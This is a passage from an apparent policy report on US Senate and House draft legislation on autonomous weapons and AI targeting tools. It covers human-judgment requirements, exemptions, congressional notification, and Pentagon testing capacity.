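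The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, a phrase from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. Arms Control Today reports that weapons would need a way for people to intervene and a record of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but AI could still help choose nuclear targets.

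Much of this follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Under the bill, each weapon review expires after three years. Its exemption for supervised systems that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks is broader than the one in Directive 3000.09. The directive waives only the senior review for these systems, while the bill also waives its general duties to monitor and test them. The bill also omits the directive's condition that the system defend a place or vehicle with people in it. The bill's separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment has no such exemption.

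Another clause exempts a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress, and the exemption takes effect unless one of them objects within 30 days. Thirty days is a reasonable time to object, provided the committees get enough test data to judge the secretary's finding.

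The House draft would cover earlier steps in the kill chain. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The new rules would also have to cover AI that helps plan operations, develop targets, match weapons to them or recommend attacks. Clark calls this a "big change" because the rules would then apply to software like Maven. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but expects the restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as AI improves.

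The section leaves the details to the Pentagon, including how much human involvement each category of system needs, and lets current operations continue while officials write the rules. The Senate draft depends on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.
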